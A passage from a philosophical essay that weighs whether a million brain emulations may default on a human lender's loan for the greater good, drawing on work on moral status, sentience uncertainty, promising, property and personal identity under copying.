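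Aaronson's principle applies to killing and has almost no bearing on welfare. If somebody tortures an emulation for an hour and then restores it from a backup made that morning, no knowledge worth keeping is lost, so the principle gives no reason to object. But if emulations can feel, this one has spent an hour in agony. The principle also gives no reason to object to an hour of human pain, as long as it does no lasting damage. A moral code that includes the principle therefore needs another one to deal with suffering.

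It also probably doesn't fully explain why killing is wrong. Aaronson says that murder deprives society of a unique store of knowledge and experience. But killing a hermit whom nobody will ever meet again is still murder, even though he has little to offer society. In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson himself wonders how a killing could be murder or not depending on "whether there's a printout in a closet" on the other side of the world.

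Having copies or a backup makes an emulation's death less serious, while a long potential lifespan makes it more so. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a being that splits into five, each with all its memories. If one of the five dies ten minutes later, this seems less tragic than the death of somebody unique. They also describe an eighty-year-old woman with ten years left to live and an artificial twin with a thousand. If the twin has no backup, its death is arguably the greater tragedy.

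In the comfortable version of the repayment case nobody dies, so none of this helps the lender. In the destitute version her death is permanent, while the emulations' losses need not be. An emulation that repays its share can run at double speed some other year. Even if repayment forced all million emulations to shut down, their files could be stored until somebody paid to restart them. They might lose jobs and friends, but the lender would lose everything. This gives her a stronger claim without treating an emulation's welfare as less important than hers. If she had once sold a scan of her brain, Aaronson's principle would protect her less because much of what she knew would survive her, but few people would think this made her death matter less to her.

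### Degrees of status

Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish sentience, the capacity to feel, from sapience, which includes self-awareness and the ability to respond to reasons. On a common view, a mouse has some moral status because it is sentient, and an adult human has more because she is also sapient. An artificial being with both would, on this view, have the same moral status as an adult human.

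The philosopher Shelly Kagan develops a graded view of this kind in his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*. He holds that status rises with mental capacities such as abstract thought, self-awareness, long-term planning, creativity and the ability to make one's own choices, and that the same amount of welfare counts for more in a being with higher status. One of his arguments is that if mice had the same status as humans, they would be among the worst-off members of society, because even the best mouse life contains far less welfare than an ordinary human life. Anyone who cared about equality would then have to transfer enormous resources to mice, which Kagan finds absurd. He concludes that their welfare counts for less.

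Kagan bases moral status on what an individual's mind can do and, to some extent, on what it could have been able to do. Belonging to the human species adds nothing. A faithful emulation has the same mental capacities as the person it copies, so on his view it has the same status. His argument about mice does not support ranking emulations lower, because an emulation's life can contain as much welfare as a human's.

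Altering an emulation could change its moral status. A commenter on Econlib suggested that engineers could keep an emulation's intellect but remove its self-awareness, which would lower its status on Kagan's view. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be removed to do this while leaving the rest working. Caplan expects employers to copy humble, obedient workaholics, but these traits would not lower an emulation's status, since humans who have them have the same status as any other human.

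Kagan's view also allows for beings with a higher status than ours, a possibility that *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* raises for individual digital minds. Plain emulations are poor candidates, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster has more thoughts but not new kinds of thoughts. One can also explain most of these comparisons without degrees of status. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention an alternative view on which a human and a bird have equal status, but we should save the human because she has more to lose.

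Either way, a moderate discount on emulations' welfare would not change the result in the repayment case. The comfortable lender would come first only if an emulation's welfare counted for less than 1/7,700 as much as a human's, and the destitute lender only if it counted for less than 1/600 as much. Someone who gave a mouse's welfare a hundredth of the weight of a human's would be valuing the mouse above both thresholds. It is hard to think of a ranking by mental capacities that would put a copy of a human mind so far below a mouse. A better argument for the lender would be that emulations feel nothing at all.

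### Standing without sentience

Even if she is right about that, the emulations may still have some moral standing. Kagan allows that agency, the capacity to have aims and act on them, might be enough without feeling. In an interview described in the Digital Minds Newsletter (2026), Mogensen argued that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral status.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, base an argument of this kind on the political philosophy of John Rawls. Rawls counted someone as a full and equal member of society if they had two "moral powers". The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which includes understanding and acting on fair terms of cooperation. The second is a capacity to form, revise and act on a conception of the good, meaning an idea of what is worth pursuing in life. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power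 requires sentience, so an artificial system could in principle be a person while feeling nothing. They think it would be a mistake to add a sentience requirement to keep such systems out. Rawls wanted a basis for political life that people with very different beliefs could share, and reasonable people disagree about theories of consciousness.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are writing about agents built on language models, and they don't think today's systems have Rawls's two powers, the capacities for a sense of justice and for a plan of life. Emulations are easier candidates, because an emulation of an ordinary adult has the same capacities as the adult. But Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also require the powers to persist, since Rawls attributed them to people over a complete life. An emulation with a career would qualify more clearly than a copy run for ten minutes to answer one question.

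On this basis, an emulation that felt nothing could have rights, such as the right to own property, make contracts and not be deleted for someone's convenience. It is much less clear that it could have welfare. If welfare is pleasant experience, the emulation has none, and the 693,000 units drop to zero. If welfare is getting what one wants, an emulation with aims but no feelings might still have some. The opportunity-cost argument would then depend on whether satisfying a desire is good for a being that never feels satisfied, which many philosophers doubt.

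Rawls's theory gives persons a claim to resources, because he thought citizens were entitled to a fair share of income and wealth to pursue whatever they wanted in life. The emulations are by far the poorest citizens in dollars, but a dollar keeps an emulation running for more than a month and would barely buy the lender a meal. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reject identical treatment for natural and artificial persons partly because the two need such different things to keep existing. They call for new terms of cooperation between them but do not say what they would be.

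A claim to a fair share also differs from a claim to whatever produces the most good, and it comes with obligations. If an emulation counts as a person because it can understand and keep fair agreements, it can hardly deny that the loan, which was made on fair terms, binds it.

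## Acting while unsure whether emulations matter

Nobody judging the repayment case will know for certain whether the emulations feel anything. In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds* (2018), the philosopher Jeff Sebo compares three policies for such cases. While we are unsure whether a being is sentient, an incautionary principle permits us to treat it as non-sentient, and a precautionary principle requires us to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires us to multiply the probability that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Sebo finds the incautionary principle the least plausible of the three.

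Multiplying in this way gives a being's expected moral weight. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an emulation matters as much as a human, and otherwise it does not matter at all, its interests count for a tenth of a human's. The lender's interests count in full. In the comfortable version, the emulations gain 693,000 units if they matter and the lender gains 90, so the two sides are level when

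p × 693,000 = 90, which gives p ≈ 0.00013

The break-even probability is 0.013 per cent, or about 1 in 7,700, the same as the threshold for a discount on the emulations' status. At any higher probability, keeping the money has the greater expected value. In the destitute version, the break-even probability is about 0.17 per cent, or 1 in 600.

| Probability that the emulations matter | Expected gain compared with the comfortable lender's | Expected gain compared with the destitute lender's |
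|---|---|---|
| 88% | 6,800 to 1 | 530 to 1 |
| 15% | 1,150 to 1 | 90 to 1 |
| 1% | 77 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.1% | 7.7 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.77 to 1 | 0.06 to 1 |

These figures assume that an emulation matters as much as a human if it matters at all. Anyone who doubts that too has to multiply the chance that an emulation matters by the status it would have. A 10 per cent chance of having a tenth of a human's status gives an expected status of 1 per cent of a human's.

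### How likely it is that they matter

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad also asked the 67 people in their survey how likely digital minds were. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median estimate was a 90 per cent chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience, and a 73 per cent chance that somebody would eventually create one that did. The median estimates of the chance that this would happen by a given date were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

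Participants put the chance that some brain simulation could have experiences at 88 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for machine-learning systems such as chatbots. But they gave brain simulations only a 15 per cent chance of being the first digital minds, because machine learning is advancing much faster.

The repayment case assumes that emulations exist, so the 88 per cent matters more here than the dates. It is still too high an estimate for the borrowers, since some brain simulation could be conscious even if theirs is not. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The professional forecasters were much more doubtful than the rest, at least about timing. Their median probability for a digital mind by 2040 was 15 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent among the digital-minds researchers. However, the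 88 per cent would have to be too high by a factor of nearly 7,000 before the comfortable lender came out ahead.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) give a reason to be more confident about emulations than about other software. (Saad also helped run the survey, so the paper and the survey are not independent.) They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is incoherent at first, but after the equivalent of millions of years of adjustment she can think as well as a human adult. To make her safe to sell, the company erases her memories, tricks her into believing she has escaped, and rewrites her goals whenever she makes a choice it dislikes. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this would wrong her, including brainwashing, exploitation and the destruction of earlier versions.

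They argue that very little of this depends on being sure that Emma is conscious. On present evidence, they think one could reasonably put the probability that she is conscious and has moral interests at 50 per cent or more, and that it would be unreasonable to put the chance that her interests are comparable to a human's below 1 per cent. They compare her to a coma patient who is probably conscious. It would be wrong to do something to him that would hurt if he could feel it, even if he later turned out to have felt nothing.

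Emma's counterpart in the paper is Antony, an advanced machine-learning system with a robot body and an internal hub that shares information among its parts. Bradley and Saad think he deserves moral consideration too, but his more alien psychology makes it harder to be confident about him. Emma should pass most tests for consciousness that scientists derive from the brain, because she copies the brain's organization. She is a blend that engineers kept altering, so a faithful emulation of one person would resemble a brain even more closely. This will not persuade somebody who thinks consciousness requires living tissue, and Bradley and Saad concede that science may never conclusively rule that view out. But to side with the lender on expected value, even in the destitute version, such a person has to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that consciousness requires living tissue.

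An emulation deciding whether to repay may have evidence that a human judge lacks. As Sebo has argued elsewhere, the only mind anyone can observe directly is their own. An emulation that feels something therefore has the best possible evidence that emulations can feel, and no reason to discount its own interests or those of its copies. A human cannot simply adopt its confidence, because an emulation that felt nothing would sound just as sure.

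### One large gamble

Suppose each of the million emulations had its own separate 1 per cent chance of mattering. About 10,000 of them would then matter, almost certainly between 9,600 and 10,400. The total gain from keeping the money would reliably be close to 6,930 units, about 1 per cent of what it would be if they all mattered.

Emulations made by the same method and running on the same kind of hardware probably all feel something or all feel nothing. In that case, there is a 99 per cent chance that the money benefits nobody and a 1 per cent chance that it benefits a million. The expected gain is still 6,930 units, but in the destitute version there is now a 99 per cent chance that the lender's death benefits nobody.

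Repeating the choice does not spread the risk. An insurer can rely on averages because one customer's house fire is mostly independent of another's. But if emulations default on a thousand human lenders, whether each default did any good depends on the same unknown fact, which is whether emulations are conscious. The outcomes are less closely linked if consciousness depends on the type of chip, since a population on mixed hardware might then include some minds that feel and some that don't.

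Expected value treats the bulk discount and the gamble alike, but a risk-averse person doesn't. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, such a person gives the better possibilities less weight than their probabilities. One simple version squares the probability, so that a 1 per cent chance of a benefit counts as 0.01 per cent. The break-even probability then rises from 0.013 per cent to about 1.1 per cent in the comfortable version, and from 0.17 per cent to about 4.1 per cent in the destitute version. Somebody who puts the chance that emulations matter at 1 per cent would now repay both lenders. At 15 per cent, the emulations would still keep the money, with the balance in their favour by about 170 to 1 against the comfortable lender and 13 to 1 against the destitute one.

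Risk aversion favours the lender only if the emulations would have good lives if they feel anything, as this calculation assumes. In that case the worse possibility is that a million apparently contented minds feel nothing, and risk aversion gives it extra weight. If they would be miserable even with the money, the worse possibility is that they do feel, and the same rule roughly halves the break-even probability, to 0.0065 per cent in the comfortable version.

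### Small probabilities of enormous stakes

Multiplying probabilities by stakes gives strange results when the stakes have no limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the best-known example Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people if the victim refuses. The victim is almost certain the stranger is lying. But the stranger can name any number, and if it is large enough, the expected loss seems to exceed five dollars.

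According to *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (Sebo, 2023), a utilitarian who had to choose between a population of humans and a population of ants should bring about the ants if they would experience more pleasure in total, other things equal. Sebo extends this to creatures that probably feel nothing, such as microbes, and calls the result "Pascal's bugging". The chance that microbes are sentient may be astronomically low, but Sebo thinks nobody can currently put it at zero, because some theories imply that everything is conscious. There are so many microbes that they might take priority despite the low odds.

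Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept both results in theory but might avoid some of them in practice, because we have little idea how to help a microbe and because humanity's fate will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the long run. He also thinks self-interest, prejudice against other species and trouble grasping large numbers would make these conclusions seem wrong to us even if they were right.

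The repayment case partly avoids this problem because the sum of money is fixed. If an emulation costs 10 dollars a year to run, the combined gain of all the emulations sharing the 10 million cannot exceed a million units, however many there are. If the probability that emulations matter is below 0.009 per cent, the comfortable lender therefore always comes first.

Cheaper minds remove that protection. Suppose an engineer announces a design for minds that can live for a year on a billionth of a dollar. The 10 million dollars would double the incomes of ten quadrillion of them. Even with a one-in-a-trillion chance that they feel anything, their expected gain would be 77 times the comfortable lender's. Judged by expected value, the money should then go to the engineer.

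An obvious remedy is to ignore very small probabilities. Bradley and Saad mention Sebo and Robert Long's proposal that AI systems deserve some consideration once their chance of being conscious reaches one in a thousand, a standard that Sebo and Long consider stricter than most. Anyone who ignored lower probabilities would dismiss the engineer. The comfortable lender's break-even probability would rise to 0.1 per cent, while the destitute lender's would not change. Any such cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because a tiny change in the evidence can take a population from counting for nothing to outweighing everybody else.

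Emulations easily meet this threshold if Bradley and Saad are right that their chance of mattering is at least 1 per cent. Airlines are not allowed to expose passengers to a risk of death anywhere near 1 per cent, and nobody thinks aircraft safety rules are a case of Pascal's mugging. The Pascal's mugging objection is much stronger when applied to microbes and exotic minds that take few resources to run than to copies of human brains.

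### Erring on the side of caution

Some philosophers favour more precaution than expected value calls for. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) illustrate the difference in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. Giving up 1 unit to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary good sense, since the expected loss is 10. Under strict precaution, one would sometimes give up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, even though the expected loss is only 5.

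Their essay reviews two books that recommend caution towards beings that might be sentient. Jonathan Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) begins with Kate Bainbridge, a patient whose doctors carried out agonizing procedures on her without sedation because they wrongly believed she was unconscious. Birch proposes three principles:

1. We should not cause gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through recklessness.
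2. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and tells us enough to identify and reduce the risks to its welfare. It is reckless to create risks of suffering for such a being without considering which precautions would be proportionate.
3. Informed and inclusive democratic bodies, such as citizens' panels, should decide what is proportionate.

Birch argues that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing tends to do terrible harm, while the opposite mistake is often less serious and easier to control. An emulation would very probably count as a sentience candidate. But his principles are about suffering, so they offer the emulations little support unless repaying the human would make them suffer.

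Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) has a chapter called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". Taken literally, the title sets the probability of mattering at 100 per cent and restores the full ratios of 7,700 and 600 to 1, but in the text Sebo is neutral between this view and expected weight. He had already argued in *Moral Circle Explosion* (2022), a chapter for another book, for giving at least some consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems.

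Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that such principles would demote humanity, and that Birch and Sebo stop just short of admitting this. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If they have a 10 per cent chance of being a millionth as sentient as humans, a panel that represented every species in proportion would have about a hundred members representing insects for each one representing humans. Such a panel might well think it proportionate to demolish London to save the animals that die there. Birch avoids this result by leaving decisions to panels of humans, who can be expected to protect human interests. Sebo accepts that humans may one day have to live mainly in the service of others. For now, he recommends policies that benefit everybody and allows us to put our own needs first, partly because of our relationships with one another.

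The charge is that if the principles are right, humanity loses its priority. One reviewer is tempted to accept that loss, while the other would sooner reject or qualify the principles. The same choice arises with emulations. A human panel would probably side with the lender, but if each emulation had 15 per cent of a vote, a million of them would outvote her by 150,000 to one.

It is also unclear what caution requires when protecting one party means harming another. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a runaway trolley that will destroy either a colony of ten million ants or your neighbour, and ask which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of saving two teddy bears from a fire instead of one child. He has some sympathy for erring on the side of attributing moral status too widely, but in some trade-offs he thinks neither choice is safe, so he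 wants people to estimate the probabilities as precisely as they can.

Birch's comparison of the two mistakes works well for the comfortable lender, who loses only some luxuries if the emulations keep the money and turn out to feel nothing. If the lender is destitute, the same mistake kills her, and she is the only party everyone agrees can suffer. Someone most anxious not to kill a known human for the sake of possible minds will repay her, while someone most anxious not to neglect a million possible minds will not. Both can call themselves cautious, so they must disagree about which mistake is worse.

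### Rights for possible persons

Lawmakers have to decide in advance how to treat emulations whose moral status is uncertain. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) says that a system has debatable personhood if it is reasonable to think it deserves the same moral consideration as a human, and also reasonable to think it falls far short of that. Whether a system fits this description depends on what the people judging it know, so a later generation might find the answer obvious. In a later essay, *Debatable AI Persons*, he considers five ways to treat such systems and finds serious problems with each.

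| Option | What it involves | Schwitzgebel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No rights | Owners may use, alter or delete the systems as property | If they are persons, this is the equivalent of slavery and murder |
| Full rights | They get equal rescue, votes, property, free choice of work and reproduction | Humans could die, or lose control of their future, for the sake of things that feel nothing |
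| Animal-like rights | Nobody may abuse them for fun or delete them without a good reason | Possible persons still lose whenever protecting them costs humans much |
| Credence-weighted rights | Their rights shrink in proportion to the probability that they are persons | If they are persons, they remain oppressed, and nobody can justify a precise probability |
| Patchy rights | They get full rights in some areas and none in others | If they are persons, they are second-class citizens, and humans still face serious risks |

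Schwitzgebel illustrates the weighted option with a system called Billy, who has a 15 per cent chance of being a person. Seven systems like Billy count for 1.05 humans and six count for 0.9, so a rescuer should save seven of them over one human, but the human over six. If these systems had full rights, the rescuer would have to save even two of them over the human, although they are probably ordinary artefacts. Under the weighted option, if all seven have the same design, there is still an 85 per cent chance that none of them is a person and the human dies without any person being saved.

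Fractional rights would also be hard to enforce. Billy might have 15 per cent of a vote and pay an 85 per cent tax on his income. If the fine for cheating someone is usually five times the money taken, the fine for cheating Billy would be only three-quarters of the money taken, so the cheat would make a profit.

Patchy rights seem most workable of the five to Schwitzgebel, since they mostly use existing legal categories. He suggests that possible persons might have free speech and protection against robbery and murder, but no right to reproduce or to be rescued. Their wealth might also be capped at a generous middle-class level. He would still prefer that nobody created such beings unless it was truly necessary, but that advice doesn't help with emulations that already exist and owe money.

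Rights of this kind would probably favour the destitute lender, who needs rescue, while the emulations have no right to it. These rights would also stop the emulations from spending the money on copies. An income of 20 dollars a year is far below any middle-class cap, so the cap would not stop them from keeping it. Protection against robbery would cover whatever belongs to the emulations, but the lender will say that the 10 million dollars does not belong to them.

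## Whether a debt may be set aside for a better use

If the emulations are conscious, each of them counts as much as a human, and their gains add up, then keeping the 10 million dollars does more good than repaying it. The lender can accept all this and still ask for her money, because her claim is that they owe it to her, whoever would benefit from it most.

### Whose choice it is

If the lender had only hoped for a gift, the emulations could reasonably compare what the money would do for her with what it would do for them. But a bank cashier who thinks a customer's savings would do more good at a hospital may be right, and still has no business choosing between the two uses. Opportunity cost helps people choose among the options they are entitled to take, but it doesn't determine which options those are.

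Borrowed money normally becomes the borrower's property, and the lender gets a right to payment, not to particular dollars. Many legal systems release borrowers who can't pay, but these emulations can pay and still have enough to live on. So if the lender's right is genuine, they must pay her, though they may choose which dollars to use.

In a 1955 essay quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a promise as giving its recipient temporary authority over one part of the promiser's conduct. Owens argues in *A Simple Theory of Promising* that people often want this authority for its own sake. Someone who accepts the promise of a lift home wants to know whether the lift will happen and also to be the one who decides.

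On this view, only the lender can release the emulations from the debt, though the welfare figures could be used to try to persuade her. A well-off lender who agreed with Singer might conclude that she ought to forgive the debt, and perhaps refusing would be wrong. But Hart distinguished having a right from doing what is right, so she could still have a right to payment even if she were wrong to insist on it.

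### Promises worth a thousand units

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, objected that utilitarians treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of our actions. People are also related as creditor and debtor, promiser and promisee, or friend and friend, and each relationship creates what Ross called a prima facie duty, one that we must carry out unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Three of the duties on his list depend on what has already happened:

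- **Fidelity** is keeping one's promises, including implicit ones. It applies directly to the loan.
- **Reparation** is making up for a wrong one has done. If the emulations wrongly default, they acquire this duty too, and the obvious way to fulfil it is to pay her.
- **Gratitude** is returning services. The lender paid for the emulations' first hardware, but she did so as a business deal, so this duty may add little.

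Beneficence, the duty to make others better off, weighs against these duties. Ross thought it much less clear that we have a duty to increase our own pleasure. An emulation therefore can't easily cite a duty to enjoy its own 10 dollars, though it can cite the benefit to the other 999,999.

Ross asks us to imagine that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. He thinks few of us would feel bound to break the promise for the sake of one unit. He thinks the same even if the 1,001 units would go to the person who received the promise, because we promised a particular service, not just any benefit. The emulations therefore couldn't settle the debt by giving the lender something they considered better for her. Lovett and Riedener (2024) give the more everyday example of promising to pick up a friend from the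 airport, which you should do even if you could do more good working for an effective charity.

In the comfortable version of the repayment case, if repayment were worth 1,000 units, keeping the money would be worth about 7.7 million. Ross says that only a much greater disparity than 1,001 to 1,000 would justify breaking the promise, and this one is enormous. His general rule is that beneficence comes first only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, as when he would miss a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident. The good at stake here is arguably great enough, but a debt of 10 million dollars isn't trivial, and Ross counts keeping promises among our most stringent duties. Beyond that he offers no formula, only careful judgment of the particular case, which he calls "highly fallible". His followers could disagree about the comfortable lender,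 but it is harder to see how they could let the destitute one die for the sake of other people's leisure.

### Assurance and entitlement

Ross thought it self-evident that promises bind. Scanlon tried to explain why in *What We Owe to Each Other*. His Principle F applies when you deliberately lead someone to expect that you will do something, you know she wants to be assured of it, you intend to assure her, and you both understand this. You must then do it unless she releases you or you have a special justification. Scanlon argues that people's reasons for wanting reliable assurances are stronger than others' reasons for wanting to be free to mislead them.

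Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) summarizes one of his examples, in which a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. The promise binds you even though he would have behaved the same way without it. The lender has a further complaint, because she relied on the assurance when she handed over her money.

Scanlon compares the objections of individuals one at a time, as he did with the injured worker and the football fans. The lender's objection to losing 10 million dollars would therefore be compared with a single emulation's objection to losing 10 dollars, even if the emulations argued that a million doubled incomes are a special justification.

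Nozick's case for the lender depends more on ownership than on promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes his view that individuals have rights which limit what any person or group may do to them. In his entitlement theory, whether people justly own something doesn't depend on how much they would benefit from it. They justly own it if they fairly acquired it when nobody owned it, received it by voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, or received it to correct a past injustice.

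Nozick's best-known example is close to the repayment case. A million basketball fans each pay 25 cents to see Wilt Chamberlain play, and he ends the season 250,000 dollars richer. Nozick argues that if the fans were entitled to their money beforehand, Chamberlain is entitled to it afterwards, however unequal the result. The emulations also agreed to a transfer that makes one person rich. Unlike the fans, they received what they were buying before paying for it, and they are now reconsidering the price.

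If a right to property depends on how the property was acquired, an unjust acquisition in the past can undermine it. In *Nozick on Appropriation*, Cohen asks why the first people to turn common resources into private property were not stealing them from everyone else. If Nozick has no answer, the lender may never have been entitled to the money she lent. But the emulations then have no better title to it, or to the hardware they bought with it. Cohen's objection supports sharing wealth with everyone rather than letting debtors keep it.

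### Paying only when it pays

An act-utilitarian judges each action by its own consequences, so she repays a debt only when repayment does more good than default. She can add that default does harm that Ross's example leaves out, by making people less willing to trust borrowers. If default reduced the emulations' incomes by just under 7 per cent for the next ten years, they would lose everything they gained from it. That is quite possible in an economy where new copies start life on borrowed money.

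Ross replies that however much harm the loss of trust does, we can imagine an alternative whose benefits slightly outweigh it. The act-utilitarian must then break the promise, and Ross doubts that anyone thinks about promises this way. He also asks us to imagine two men dying with no one else present, one of whom has promised the other something. Nobody will ever hear whether he kept his promise, so breaking it wouldn't affect general trust, but he still seems to have a duty to keep it. The emulations would be in a similar position if they could disguise their default as an accident.

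A consequentialist could instead count a broken promise as bad in itself. If defaulting on the debt breaks a single promise, that breach would have to be as bad as losing about 693,000 units of welfare to change the result. If each of the million emulations breaks its own promise, each breach would only have to be as bad as halving somebody's income for a year.

Rule-utilitarians judge actions by the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. In 1955 Rawls compared promising to baseball, whose rules make a home run possible. A batter who asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole, just this once, would misunderstand the game. In the same way, a debtor who asks whether repayment is best on the whole is reopening a question that promising is meant to settle.

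Hume had defended a similar idea about property two centuries earlier. He observed that when a good man returns a fortune to a miser, the public may be worse off, but everyone benefits from the system of property that requires it. He thought promises were also a human invention for mutual advantage. However, he was mainly explaining how people come to feel bound by such conventions, whereas a rule-utilitarian wants to show that people should obey them.

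The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* sets out the standard objection that following a rule when breaking it would do more good is irrational "rule-worship". If the rule exists to do good, one might as well add an exception, such as that borrowers must repay unless default would do a thousand times more good. But in Hanson's world, almost any large loan from a rich human to a great many poor emulations would meet even that threshold. Lenders would notice and stop making such loans. A rule-utilitarian therefore has a good reason to reject this exception, though perhaps not an exception that applied only when lives were at stake.

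Scanlon raises a different objection, that accounts based on the practice of promising make default an offence against everybody who relies on promises, when it chiefly wrongs the lender. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace responded by combining the two approaches. They use the practice to explain why people can trust a promise, and the betrayal of that trust to explain who has a complaint.

### A loan nobody would have made

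Opportunity-cost reasoning is a particular problem for borrowers because lenders can predict it. Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert who promises to reward a driver for taking him home. The man cannot lie convincingly and knows that once he is home, he will have no reason to pay. The driver sees this and leaves him in the desert.

Emulations might be just as easy to read. Caplan expects employers to learn what an emulation can do by running a few dozen copies under pressure. A lender could test honesty the same way, by giving a copy some money and a chance to keep it. If the copy argued that a million poor minds had a better use for the money, the lender would refuse the original a loan, leaving it with no hardware or windfall to put to better use.

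The emulations could reply that this was a reason to be trustworthy before they got the loan. Now that they have the hardware, defaulting won't make it disappear. That reply is fair if all that matters is which choice has the best results from now on. But if they already planned to default when they borrowed, they got the money by deceit. If they were sincere and later changed their minds, they did not lie, but they are still taking advantage of a practice that works only because other borrowers repay.

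Under the principle of fairness that Rawls develops in *A Theory of Justice*, people who have voluntarily accepted the benefits of a just institution must do their part in it, even when they would gain by free-riding. The borrowers accepted a very large benefit, since the loan paid for the machines that run their minds.

### When enough is at stake

Some philosophers think the debt binds whatever the consequences. Kant, as Ross describes him, allowed no exception to the duty to pay debts, even to relieve distress. Threshold deontologists hold that duties such as keeping promises and not harming the innocent override the general good only until the consequences of obeying them become bad enough. Breaking them is then permissible. The usual example is torturing one innocent person, which might be wrong if it saved two lives but permissible if it saved a thousand. The threshold can be the same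 for every duty, or it can vary so that a minor wrong takes less to justify than a serious one.

Doubling a million incomes probably wouldn't reach such a threshold. Philosophers introduced thresholds to deal with catastrophes, and there is no catastrophe if the emulations pay. Their total gains are huge, but supporters of limited aggregation may refuse to count the total. A default would be easier to defend if the threshold depended only on the ratio of total gains to losses, since few people would require a ratio above 7,700 to 1 for breaking an ordinary promise.

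Suppose the emulations have no other income, and all million of them will be permanently deleted if they repay the lender. If saving a thousand lives can justify torture, saving a million can surely justify defaulting on a loan, which is a much smaller wrong. The comfortable lender would have to wait for repayment. The destitute lender would probably go unpaid too, even though she would die, because on almost any threshold view it is permissible to break a promise to one person to prevent a million deaths. The result is less clear if the emulations' files could be stored until someone paid to restart them.

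Passing the threshold does not necessarily cancel the debt. On one reading of prima facie duties in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who justifiably fails to carry out a duty may still owe an apology or compensation. On that reading, the emulations should keep only what they need to survive and pay the rest with interest when they can.

Critics ask why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. They also point out that someone just short of the threshold could reach it by putting more people in danger. Emulations could easily do this by copying themselves. If the threshold were a thousand lives and 900 borrowers faced deletion, they could make another hundred copies. Excluding copies made after the loan would prevent this, but those copies might then reasonably ask whether they owe anything.

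### Which emulations owe the money

Suppose a thousand emulations signed the loan agreement and the other 999,000 are copies they made later. Each copy remembers signing, but none existed at the time.

Many philosophers hold that a person can't survive by branching into two. If they are right, a borrower who copied himself would cease to exist, leaving two new people who had never borrowed anything. Walker (2020), in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature*, argues that we have good moral reasons to reject any theory of identity that rules out branching, especially in cases of punishment, because a criminal might otherwise escape justice by duplicating himself. Walker's alternative uses the distinction between a type and its tokens, such as a novel and its printed copies, to let one person continue in several duplicates.

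Even if every copy continues the borrower, the debt must not multiply, or a million copies of someone who owed 10 million dollars would together owe 10 trillion. If the copies owe the debt jointly, as in the repayment case, the lender could ask each for 10 dollars, though she might want a right to collect more from some if others refused to pay.

When the copy was made also matters. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (Schwitzgebel 2026), an artificial person called Shriya dies in a parachuting accident, and a new Shriya is started from a five-month-old backup. The new Shriya learns that her predecessor had promised to give lectures in China. Schwitzgebel thinks that perhaps she should give them, but that the case would be weaker if the backup were five years old, and weaker still if it dated from childhood. He also considers what she could say in her defence if her predecessor had committed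 a crime after the backup was made. She could argue that if somebody had started the backup at once, there would have been two Shriyas, and the second would not be responsible for what the first did later.

By the same reasoning, a copy that branched off before the loan owes nothing, while one that branched off afterwards may owe a share. Borrowers could try to escape the debt by deleting themselves and restarting from backups made the day before they signed. But Schwitzgebel's new Shriya also receives her predecessor's possessions. Emulations that restart on the hardware the loan paid for, and keep the 10 million dollars, can hardly claim that the debt belongs only to their predecessors.

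### Changed minds and new bodies

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) offers a different excuse that emulations could use for not repaying a debt. Parfit argues that a person's survival consists largely in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. When they become very weak, we might speak of a later self, and he thinks it becomes more plausible that this self is not bound by old promises. The lender can't easily guard against this, because although someone can promise to help you and all your later selves, it is doubtful that anyone can promise on behalf of their own later selves.

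Speed makes this excuse much stronger for emulations than for humans. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human would live through 10,000 years during a ten-year loan. By the time repayment was due, it might have as little in common with the borrower as we have with someone from the Stone Age. A sensible lender would therefore ask fast emulations to repay within days.

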